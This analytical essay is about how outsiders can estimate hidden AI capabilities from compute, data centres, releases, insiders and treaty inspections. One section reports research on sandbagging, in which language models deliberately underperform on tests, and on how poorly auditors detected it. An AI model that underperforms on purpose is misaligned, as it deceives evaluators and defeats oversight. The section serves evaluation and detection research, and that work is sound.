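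Giving outsiders access to a lab doesn't always give the public evidence it can check. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company let it see a great deal of internal evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind them to protect information that might help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". The company plans to give outside evaluators permanent places there.

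All these cases come from companies whose managers or employees talked. For example, in July OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model the company had used internally until it behaved in unwanted ways. A developer whose managers and employees all stayed silent would not appear in such a list, so its gap could be larger than any of these.

### Models that underperform on purpose

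Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might do it by itself, or a developer might train it to. There seems to be no confirmed case of a developer releasing a model it had trained to hide its abilities from outsiders, but researchers have built such models to see whether testers could spot them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could on certain tests. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 hours trying to identify the underperforming models without retraining any of them. It judged only one of the five correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the two underperformers. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models,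 it got two right, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Retraining was far better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models had deliberately underperformed. A single worked example of the right kind of problem restored both of those models to full performance. It also improved some of the other models, so the testers couldn't treat improvement as proof of deliberate underperformance. An inspector would need that proof to accuse a developer, but an analyst who only wants to measure the model's ability can use the higher score.

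Taylor and colleagues had only one team of testers and a handful of models, too few to calculate a detection rate. Their models may also have been easier to restore than one that came to underperform on its own. Training on examples from other kinds of problem did not restore the ability, so testers have to know which ability they are looking for. They also need to be able to retrain the model, which is always possible with downloaded weights but often not through an interface.

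Simpler tests catch only clumsy cheating. Psychologists use one to check whether patients are exaggerating memory problems. If each question has four options, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 right. The chance of getting ten or fewer is below one in a thousand, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models that had been told to do badly. They mostly favoured an answer in a particular position, such as the second option, and did not systematically avoid the right one. That pattern can itself reveal deliberate underperformance, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate an honest model's pattern of answers.

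Training a detector on the model's internal activity is more promising. Such detectors caught some of the deception in Taylor's contest but also raised false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which reviews research up to late 2026, says the detectors work differently from model to model and have difficulty recognising new types of deception.

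Most developers who want to hide a capability would not bother making a released model underperform, because not releasing it is easier and safer. Underperformance matters when the developer has to hand the model over, for example to a government that tests every model before release.

### Why Chinese developers give models away

Outsiders know a lot about Chinese AI because most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. Luong reports that by March 2026, other people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

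Chinese developers release their models largely for commercial reasons. Free models attract users, whose improvements and feedback help the developer make the next version. Chinese customers are also less willing to pay for software than Western ones. Developers that charge for their models charge little. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much as GPT-5.2 and had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. The Chinese government supports the approach because it wants AI used throughout the economy. None of these reasons involves openness with foreign analysts, so developers could stop providing this evidence as soon as the business case changed.

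That may already be happening. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July 2026, says Chinese developers have begun to close some models to make money, and cites a Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones. The trend isn't uniform. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that month, it at first offered the model only through its own website and interface, but promised to publish the weights (Willison 2026).

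Four ChinaTalk contributors estimated the chance that Beijing would reserve the first Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos for the state and release at most a weakened version to the public. Their estimates were 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. These are guesses, and their spread reflects how little outsiders know. The contributor who said 45% argued that a model is easier to hide than the factories and mines of China's earlier secret projects, but that finding staff would be harder because the best researchers all know one another.

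Closing the models would stop outsiders from counting a new model's parameters, studying its design or retraining it to look for hidden abilities. Copies of the older weights would survive, but the lower bound they set on capability would become more out of date every month. If China also blocked foreign users, outsiders would have to go through resellers like the ones that failed so many of Zhang's checks, or else accept the announced scores.

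### Testing the release itself

A developer can withhold a model and still use it for research, programming or intelligence, so release is one of the easiest traces to suppress. The developer mainly loses income and feedback from users. A company that has to pay for its next training run will feel that loss within months, whereas a state project with a secure budget might not feel it at all.

Downloadable weights do much better than interface access on the tests about record-keepers and copies, because once thousands of people have the file, the developer can't edit their copies or take them back. With an interface, the developer keeps the only copy of the model, and outsiders have only the answers they saved.

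Weights are the hardest form of release to fake, because a model that solves new problems can't exist unless someone was able to build it, though the builder may not be the company whose name is on it. Released weights don't show what a developer might be keeping back, so outsiders have to estimate that from other evidence, starting with how large a model the developer's chips could have trained.

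## How much does computing power say about capability?

The signs that are hardest to hide, such as data halls, cooling towers and chips from a foreign supplier, measure the resources that go into AI development, but outsiders want to know how capable the resulting models are. An analyst might estimate a data centre's power to within 40% and still have little idea how good its owner's models are.

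### From chips to capability

The number of operations in a training run depends on how many chips work on it, how fast they work and for how long:

$$F = N \times s \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $F$ is the total FLOP, $N$ is the number of chips the developer has, $s$ is the share of them working on this run, $p$ is each chip's top speed, $u$ is the fraction of that speed it reaches on average, and $t$ is the running time in seconds. Outsiders can estimate $N$ from trade records or cooling equipment, and manufacturers publish $p$, but $s$, $u$ and $t$ are usually guesses.

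Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s. If it uses 10% of them for one training run lasting a month, at 30% of their top speed, the run uses about $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If it uses 80% of them for four months, at 50% of their top speed, the run uses about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, more than 50 times as much. The site could look the same from above in both cases.

Even if we knew the exact number of operations, we couldn't tell from it how capable the model is, because a developer with better algorithms (the procedures for building and training a model) or better data gets more capability from the same computing power.

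### Chips that work for someone else

Colossus shows how badly an outsider can misjudge the share. By May 2026, xAI had agreed to rent all of the original Memphis site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The buildings and chips did not move, so an analyst working from photographs would have kept attributing roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents to xAI instead of Anthropic.

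Many AI chips are not used for frontier work. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI rented. But outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its computing power to choose advertisements and posts for its users, so its AI laboratory probably had less computing power than OpenAI.

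Some of the chips sold aren't running yet because they take time to install. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in use by then if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

Anthropic has proposed that laboratories report how they divide their computing power between uses, which outsiders now have to guess. A developer that wanted to mislead outsiders would have no reason to report this accurately.

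### How quickly methods improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much computing better methods save. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. The GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

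where $C$ is a model's capability, $k$ is how strongly capability rises with training compute, and $b$ is everything else, including algorithms and data. With their average $k$ of 0.168, doubling the compute adds about 0.12 points, a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

To find $k$, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share methods and data. With $k$ fixed, they found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Each year, therefore, a developer could reach a given capability with about a sixth of the compute ($e^{-0.297/0.168}$).

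The sixfold figure is very uncertain. If $k$ is small, extra computing explains little of the progress and better methods explain the rest. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain each year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They also left out distilled models, so the estimate excludes the savings a developer can make by copying a stronger model.

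Leading models improved by about 0.55 points a year, so better methods account for a little over half of that. The remainder implies that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's separate estimate of four- to fivefold. The agreement doesn't confirm the sixfold figure, because Ho and colleagues attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods.

### What Anthropic disclosed

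Few developers publish their training compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that indirect estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, equivalent to nearly two years of progress in methods at a rate of sixfold a year. Half of the models that Ritchie's team at Our World in Data wanted to chart had no estimate, and most of those missing one were leading models.

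In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Such official figures are rare, and public estimates had typically been too high.

That is a small amount of computing for such a large company. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of top speed, they could complete $10^{26}$ FLOP in under three days. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. The company's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026 alone, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The rest presumably went on serving customers, experiments, abandoned runs and unreleased models. An analyst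 who inferred the size of Anthropic's training runs from its fleet or its budget would have greatly overestimated them.

Outsiders can't check Kaplan's statement, and Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient. But the company has to know its training compute for regulatory reporting, so a false public figure would be risky. Anthropic has also argued for stricter rules that would cover more of its own models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wants regulation of large developers to start at $10^{25}$ FLOP, because a $10^{26}$ threshold misses some capable models. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he has no access to their data, so the figure may not apply to other companies.

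"Most" also allows for exceptions. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, and halved that guess after Kaplan's disclosure.

In other data from Kaplan, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. The scores came from tests with different settings, so small gaps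 mean little. Still, someone who knew only the pretraining results would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

### From 360 MW to 10 MW

Suppose a developer trains a leading model at a 360 MW site with 360,000 H100s. Running at 40% of top speed for three months, the chips complete about $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, a developer could train an equally good model two years later with 1/36 of the compute, or about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That would take 10,000 H100s three months at a 10 MW site, which is about the size at which data centres become hard to recognise from space.

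The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement.

| Gain in efficiency each year | Where the rate comes from | Power needed two years later |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of Ho and colleagues' range | 360 MW |
| 4-fold | Llama 2 models | 23 MW |
| 6-fold | Central estimate | 10 MW |
| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 models | 0.9 MW |
| 50-fold | Top of the range | 0.14 MW |

The calculation assumes the same chips throughout. If computing per watt also improves 1.6-fold a year, as Scher and Thiergart estimate, the 10 MW falls to about 4 MW.

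Other assumptions probably make the site look too small. The concealer has to know the new methods, and leading laboratories now keep many of them secret. Methods may also save less in small runs than in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a more efficient model design that saves a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOP but a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether the saving varies with scale, so they assume it doesn't. If the saving were only fourfold a year at the size of the hidden run, the site would need 23 MW and be easier to find.

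Someone willing to wait could train a capable model in secret without any further improvement in methods. At the same 40% utilization, a 10 MW cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete $10^{26}$ FLOP in about ten months, enough for most of the Claude models of 2026 if its owner's methods were as good as Anthropic's. BackslashN concludes that Kaplan's figures are bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If the first Fable model took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take $10^{26}$ FLOP, though both the original figure and the efficiency gain are guesses.

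### DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over deterrence

Governments might act on such estimates. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a way to deter any state from trying to dominate others by building superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every field). Rival states would threaten to sabotage such a project with cyberattacks or even missiles. For this to work, each state has to know roughly how far the others have got.

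Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence proposal, emphasise chips, compute and data centres. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold considers these important but potentially unreliable proxies for progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new model design that put China ahead without any unusual purchases or construction.

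Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. The Cipher Brief, a security publication that Arnold quotes, reported that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

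R1 is good evidence that an analyst who looks mainly at chips can underestimate a developer, but weaker evidence that computing power has stopped mattering. At sixfold a year, a developer that reaches a given level of capability a year after the leader needs only a sixth as much compute, so the trend predicts that models trained with far less compute will soon match the leader's earlier ones. Arnold gives no figures for R1's cost, and the price of a single training run would leave out the experiments and earlier models behind it. Inattention may also partly explain the surprise, since The Cipher Brief suggests that intelligence agencies hadn't gone beyond initial research on DeepSeek.

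Arnold also worries that progress could come too suddenly for anyone to react. Ho and colleagues tested how soon they could detect a change of pace from public test scores. In simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. In real data, it found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold in about April 2024, just short of their threshold. The method relies on testing released models, so it would miss a breakthrough that a developer kept secret.

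In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would reduce them through talks, inspections and graduated threats. They also say that most projections put months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

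This defends deterrence as a policy, but it doesn't make chips a better measure of progress. If anything, Hendrycks and Khoja concede Arnold's point about visibility. They do say that frontier development needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They offer this as a reason the sites are vulnerable to attack, but anything that big would also be hard to hide.

Kaplan's figures weaken that argument for a single training run, since $10^{26}$ FLOP doesn't require an enormous site. The argument is stronger for the activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, a huge fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human help. Every copy of a model needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments.

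### What the largest clusters are for

The leading developers act as if they need more chips. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and its computing power grew about fourfold a year. IT之家 reports that McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress but still considers compute an important foundation of AI research and development. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so today's savings in compute may depend on computing that earlier teams did.

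Some of this spending is a poor measure of research, because the companies also need chips to serve their customers. A secret state project with few users could do without most of those chips. Computing power also doesn't reliably show which company leads. Anthropic had less of it than OpenAI at the end of 2025, though it may have caught up since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026.

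How much a developer could achieve in secret with a small cluster depends on whether it needs the most capable model. On the trend Ho and colleagues measured, a model that matches the frontier of two years ago is 1.1 points behind, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That gap might be decisive in a race for dominance. But a model at the older level may be capable enough to break into computer networks, for example, and developers need less computing power each year to reach that level.

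Huawei's Horinger site is far too small to rival Colossus 2, but its 81,000 H100-equivalents could still complete $10^{26}$ FLOP in about five weeks if they averaged 40% of their rated speed. A developer using methods a year behind Anthropic's would need six times as long, or about seven months, to match a model that Anthropic trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP. Satellite images of the site therefore do little to rule out a developer training a model there as good as most of the Claude models of 2026.

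## Where would a determined concealer succeed?

Analysts can't tell from photographs of a known site like Horinger what its owner is training there, so they need other evidence as well. A second or third method adds less if the concealer can defeat several of them with the same trick.

### Three methods and one smelter

Suppose three methods could reveal a secret data centre. Satellite images of cooling equipment miss such a site 50% of the time, electricity records miss it 40% of the time, and trade records miss it 60% of the time. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss the site is

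$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.12$$

Three methods that each miss about half of all secret sites would together catch 88% of them.

The owner could instead put the chips inside an aluminium smelter, where the smelter's equipment would disguise the cooling and its enormous electricity bill would disguise the extra load. Even if each method still works as well on average, satellite images and electricity records would now tend to fail at the same sites. At worst, satellite images miss every site that the electricity records miss, so both fail 40% of the time instead of 20%. The chance that all three methods miss the site then rises to $0.4 \times 0.6$, or 24%. It could go higher only if the trade records also tended to fail at those sites.

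Whether the methods are independent matters most when a search finds nothing. An analyst who began with a 10% estimate, and whose methods raise no false alarms, should lower it to 1.3% if the methods are independent but only to 2.6% in the smelter case. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the remaining risk by half.

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the three methods independently flags 5% of innocent sites, an analyst who investigates every flagged site will check 14% of the innocent ones. Requiring two flags cuts that to 0.7%, but if the methods also detect secret sites independently, it cuts the share of those caught from 88% to 50%. An inspector who can easily visit a site should probably act on one flag, while a journalist about to accuse a government should wait for two.

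News reports, like methods, can share a weakness. Suppose a report of a secret cluster is three times as likely to appear if the cluster exists as if it doesn't. One report raises the estimated probability that the cluster exists from 10% to 25%, and five reports from unconnected witnesses raise it to 96%. But five articles that all repeat one anonymous official should leave it at 25%, because the other four would have appeared whether or not the official was right.

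### A state that breaks a treaty

How much a cheating state has to hide depends on what the treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which set numerical limits. Some limits apply to a cluster's speed and others to the total computing in a training run. The table converts both to H100s, assuming each chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. For training runs, it gives the size of the cluster that could exceed the limit in about ten months at 40% utilization.

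| Cluster size in H100s | Proposed limits at about this size | Visible from outside if nobody hides it? | Visible if the owner hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Monitoring begins in the strictest proposal | No | No |
| 100 | One proposal requires a licence; another bans runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP | No | No |
| 1,000 | One proposal requires a licence; another bans runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Seldom | No |
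| 10,000 | One proposal bans clusters above this size | Mostly | Uncertain |
| 100,000 | One proposal bans clusters above this size; two ban runs above $10^{27}$ FLOP | Yes | Probably |

The loosest limit is more than 6,000 times the strictest. Satellites could help enforce a ban on 100,000-chip clusters, but they would be useless against a 100-chip cluster in a shipping container. A government can use its utilities' records to search for smaller sites at home, as Parshall found, but private analysts abroad don't have those records. They can't fly drones there either, because a state controls its airspace.

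A low limit also means more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably an undercount, since it omits many Chinese sites. Even so, lowering a limit from 10,000 H100s to 100 would mean checking perhaps 20 to 30 times as many known data centres, in addition to any warehouses where chips might be hidden.

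A fixed limit on chips also becomes less effective as methods improve. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, a treaty meant to keep banning equally capable models would have to lower a limit of 100,000 H100s to about 2,800 within two years. Satellites are not much use for finding clusters that small.

A state that wants to keep 100,000 H100-equivalents outside such a treaty should get them early. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a hidden cluster can contain only chips made before tracking began. Trade records would probably not expose an early purchase, since 100,000 is only about 2% of the chips with no identified owner in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025.

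The state can recruit perhaps 130 researchers, about as many as DeepSeek had in early 2025, without advertising. It publishes nothing and releases no model. If the treaty bans some research, honest scientists will also have stopped publishing on those subjects, so the state's silence would stand out less. The remaining indicators are the buildings and their power supply. The state can tell its utilities to keep quiet, but it can't stop foreign satellites from photographing cooling equipment, so it might divide the chips among ten existing factories.

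Dividing the project helps only if the sites are well disguised. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding each of ten sites, independently of the others, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If all ten use the same disguise, the chance of finding any could be as low as 10%, but an analyst who sees through the disguise once will know how to find the other nine.

A state would probably succeed in hiding 1,000 chips from open sources, and quite possibly 10,000. Hiding 100,000 would be risky. A million would be close to Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. At today's efficiency, that many chips would need hundreds of megawatts.

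### How many chips could a government fail to find?

The most detailed public estimate of what governments could miss comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In July 2026 it published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the two governments would find existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5% of the chips.

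That is far better than the 78% that analysts could trace to an owner from public data at the end of 2025, mainly because the two governments would have confidential records and inspectors. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out its side competently. Alexander says the scenario deliberately has the United States make only good choices, while its rivals cheat whenever cheating benefits them.

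A Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the discussion of the group's *Plan A*. The group puts an 80% probability on that range. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later.

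In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Alexander says 1.5% would remain untraced, which would be 3 million. That is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is better to treat it as a cautious upper limit than as the expected size of a secret project.

Half a million H100-equivalents would be hard to hide at one site. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the computers alone would need about 420 MW. If computing per watt rose 1.6-fold each year, equivalent chips bought two years later would need about 165 MW, still some sixteen times the size at which data centres become recognisable from space.

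The group thinks a project of this size would also be slow. Its central guess is that a tenfold cut in computing makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, six times slower. About half of the world's 200 million chips would go to AI research, so the covert project would have a two-hundredth of the legal researchers' computing. If the rule holds over such a large gap, progress that would take the legal researchers three months without a treaty would take the covert project about 15 years, or six and a half years with the median of 1.5 million chips. The group's 80% range for the slowdown from a tenfold cut is 3.5-fold to eightfold, and at the lower end the smaller project would need only four and a half years. Alexander reports that the group's own estimate is more than a decade.

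The calculation assumes that the secret project doesn't get much better methods. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expects researchers to discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another commenter replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. Neither gives conclusive evidence. The plan tries to slow research on new algorithms and let legal AI improve mainly through more chips, because ideas, unlike chips, can leak to a covert project. A reader of the follow-up asks what would stop a secret team from rediscovering the forbidden methods independently, and monitoring chips would not prevent that.

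Davidson objects that if the deal collapsed, the legal data centres would by then hold an immense stock of chips, which governments could quickly turn to the forbidden research. A state that expected this would not need to hide any chips. The group concedes that limiting the number of chips, and worrying less about algorithms, might be easier to enforce. But a smaller legal stock would make any secret one more valuable, because 500,000 hidden chips matter far more in a world with 5 million than in one with 200 million.

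Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about covert projects while writing, and the group lists the subject among those that most need further work. Its figures help show which assumptions matter, but nobody has tested a search of this kind.

### A firm that hides a better model

A company can hide a strong unreleased model much more easily, because it can train and run the model on computers that everyone already knows about. Its chip purchases, buildings and electricity use would look the same whether its best internal model was slightly better than its public one or vastly better. The likelihood ratio of each physical sign is therefore close to 1, and combining several signs doesn't help, because the product of their ratios is also close to 1.

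A large developer's known computing power limits what it could have trained, but the limit is too high to be useful. Suppose a company with a million H100-equivalents sets aside a tenth of them for six months and keeps serving customers with the rest. At 40% utilization, the reserved chips could complete six runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP, each as large as the largest run Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models.

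Publications and job listings are little more informative. A company that already withholds commercially valuable results can withhold a special one without changing its policy, and it can staff the project with existing employees. Its released models show only the minimum it can do. None of the six indicators reliably distinguishes a firm with a remarkable secret model from one without.

Outsiders have learned of several hidden models because people who knew about them talked or the companies chose to disclose them. A firm may also give itself away by using its model. If it suddenly solves famous problems or ships software much faster than its staff could write it, rivals will wonder how. But it can use the model only where outsiders can't see, such as in designing its next model, which is the use that most worries people who fear a runaway lead. A disciplined firm could probably hide a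 model for months, and open sources might never show how large the gap had been.

### A laggard that wants to look strong

The Soviet Union ran a bluff of this kind with real aircraft. In 1953 an American military attaché saw a new Soviet jet bomber, which NATO later named the Bison, at an airfield south of Moscow. It looked like an equivalent of the American B-52, which was just going into production. According to the CIA's history of the U-2 spy plane (1992), pictures from the 1954 May Day air show had an enormous effect on American intelligence, partly because the Bison was an original Soviet design. Newspapers and magazines soon wrote about growing Soviet air power.

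At Moscow's Aviation Day in July 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same bombers past the reviewing stand more than once. Accounts differ. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), Michael Krepon says that ten Bison and Bear bombers made six passes, so observers counted 60. In another version, ten Bisons flew out of sight and returned with eight more, so 18 aircraft looked like 28. Analysts then estimated Soviet production from the inflated count. This led to the "bomber gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* calls the gap an analytical crisis that people later blamed on this display.

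The bluff worked because the Soviet Union did have a modern bomber and exaggerated only how many it had. Sixty sightings of ten aircraft felt like a lot of evidence. Some of the audience also had motives to believe it. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions, held three months of hearings in 1956. The conclusion was that the Soviet Union already had more bombers of the B-52's class than the United States, and that the Air Force needed more money.

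Better evidence came from the cameras on American U-2s, which the Soviet Union did not control. U-2s flew five missions over the country in early July 1956. The Air Force had claimed that there were almost 100 Bisons, but according to the CIA, the flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. Because of those pictures, the White House turned down the Air Force's request for extra B-52s.

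The public argument went on because the U-2 was secret. When the CIA gave Congress lower production figures that November, it couldn't say where they came from. Some members suspected that the White House had ordered the reduction to save money, while others wondered whether the Air Force had inflated the earlier figures to get a larger budget. The photographs didn't convince everyone who could see them, either. In 1958 the Air Force was still suggesting that the missing bombers might be at airfields no U-2 had yet photographed.

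An AI laggard could use the same trick without moving any hardware. A new data centre's landlord, the cloud company that leases it and the laboratory that rents the chips may each announce the same project, and a careless analyst will count it three times. Counting chips by location avoids this error, as counting bombers at their bases did.

A laggard bluffing about its capability could fake advertisements and minor papers for almost nothing. A complete but empty data centre costs about a third as much as a working one, and heaters can imitate the heat of running computers. Large chip purchases are harder to fake because completing one gives the buyer a real cluster. The bluff is most likely to fail when testers get hold of a model, as they did within days with Reflection 70B.

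A developer bluffing about its AI capability would do best to release nothing and say that its best model is too dangerous to release. Investors could ask for a private test on problems they chose, but foreign governments could not insist on one, and some of their officials might have budgets that depend on the threat being real. The bluff could fool those governments for years, though it might also frighten a stronger rival into spending more.

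### A bunker near Beijing

Analysts can deceive themselves without a concealer's help. NDTV's *China Building Military Facility 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon* cites a Financial Times report, based on American intelligence officials, that China has been building a military command centre southwest of Beijing since mid-2024. The site covers about 1,500 acres, and satellite images show deep excavations. The complex is expected to include bunkers to protect China's leaders.

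In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, speculates that the military complex might also hide a huge data centre for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The military purpose would explain the guards, the bunkers could conceal the chips, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. Webster says his review, which he calls preliminary and non-specialist, found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there.

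Every sign that Webster mentions would also be there if the complex were only a command centre. Any wartime headquarters for a nuclear power needs deep excavations and heavy security, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The site's size isn't evidence either, because a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents might need 20,000 square metres of floor, about 0.3% of the area, and thousands of other sites in China have that much room. Webster is right that training works best on one large campus, but someone who cared most about secrecy might prefer several small sites.

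Webster adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence. That is also true, but missing evidence still doesn't support the theory. Suppose that 70% of secret data centres at such a site would show no outward sign of computing, and that a plain command centre never shows any. An analyst who put the probability of a secret data centre at 2% and found no sign should lower it to 1.4%. The drop is small because concealment often works.

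A large new substation, more cooling equipment than a headquarters could use, or records of chips going to the builders would be real evidence of an AI project at the site. The NDTV article and Webster's essay both rely on the Financial Times, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. This care matters because, under a policy like MAIM, a government that mistook the bunker for a superintelligence project might threaten to sabotage the place where China's leaders would shelter in a war.

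### What insiders and inspectors add

People who work on a project can also reveal it. A technician who installs chips in the smelter sees them even if their cooling is well disguised, so the technician's evidence is largely independent of satellite images and electricity records. If informers would miss half of such projects, independently of what the other three methods miss, the chance that nobody notices would fall from 24% to 12%.

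Concealment is much more likely to succeed when few people know about the project. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of telling an outsider in any year. Over three years, a project with 1,000 people has a 95% chance of at least one leak, while one with 130 people has a 32% chance. The 0.1% rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently. That assumption can fail if a state threatens whole families, because the threat can make everyone less likely to talk. An AI developer has less power over staff who can change jobs freely, which is one reason outsiders know more about hidden models at American firms than about secret projects in closed states.

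Checking an informer's claim usually requires an on-site inspection. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and five include protections for whistleblowers. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras in a known data centre, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the owner's declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such checks don't weaken as forbidden projects shrink, because inspectors watch each chip individually. Inspectors could therefore catch the firm that satellites can't, provided the law or a treaty lets them in. They would also have to test the firm's hidden model to learn how capable it is.

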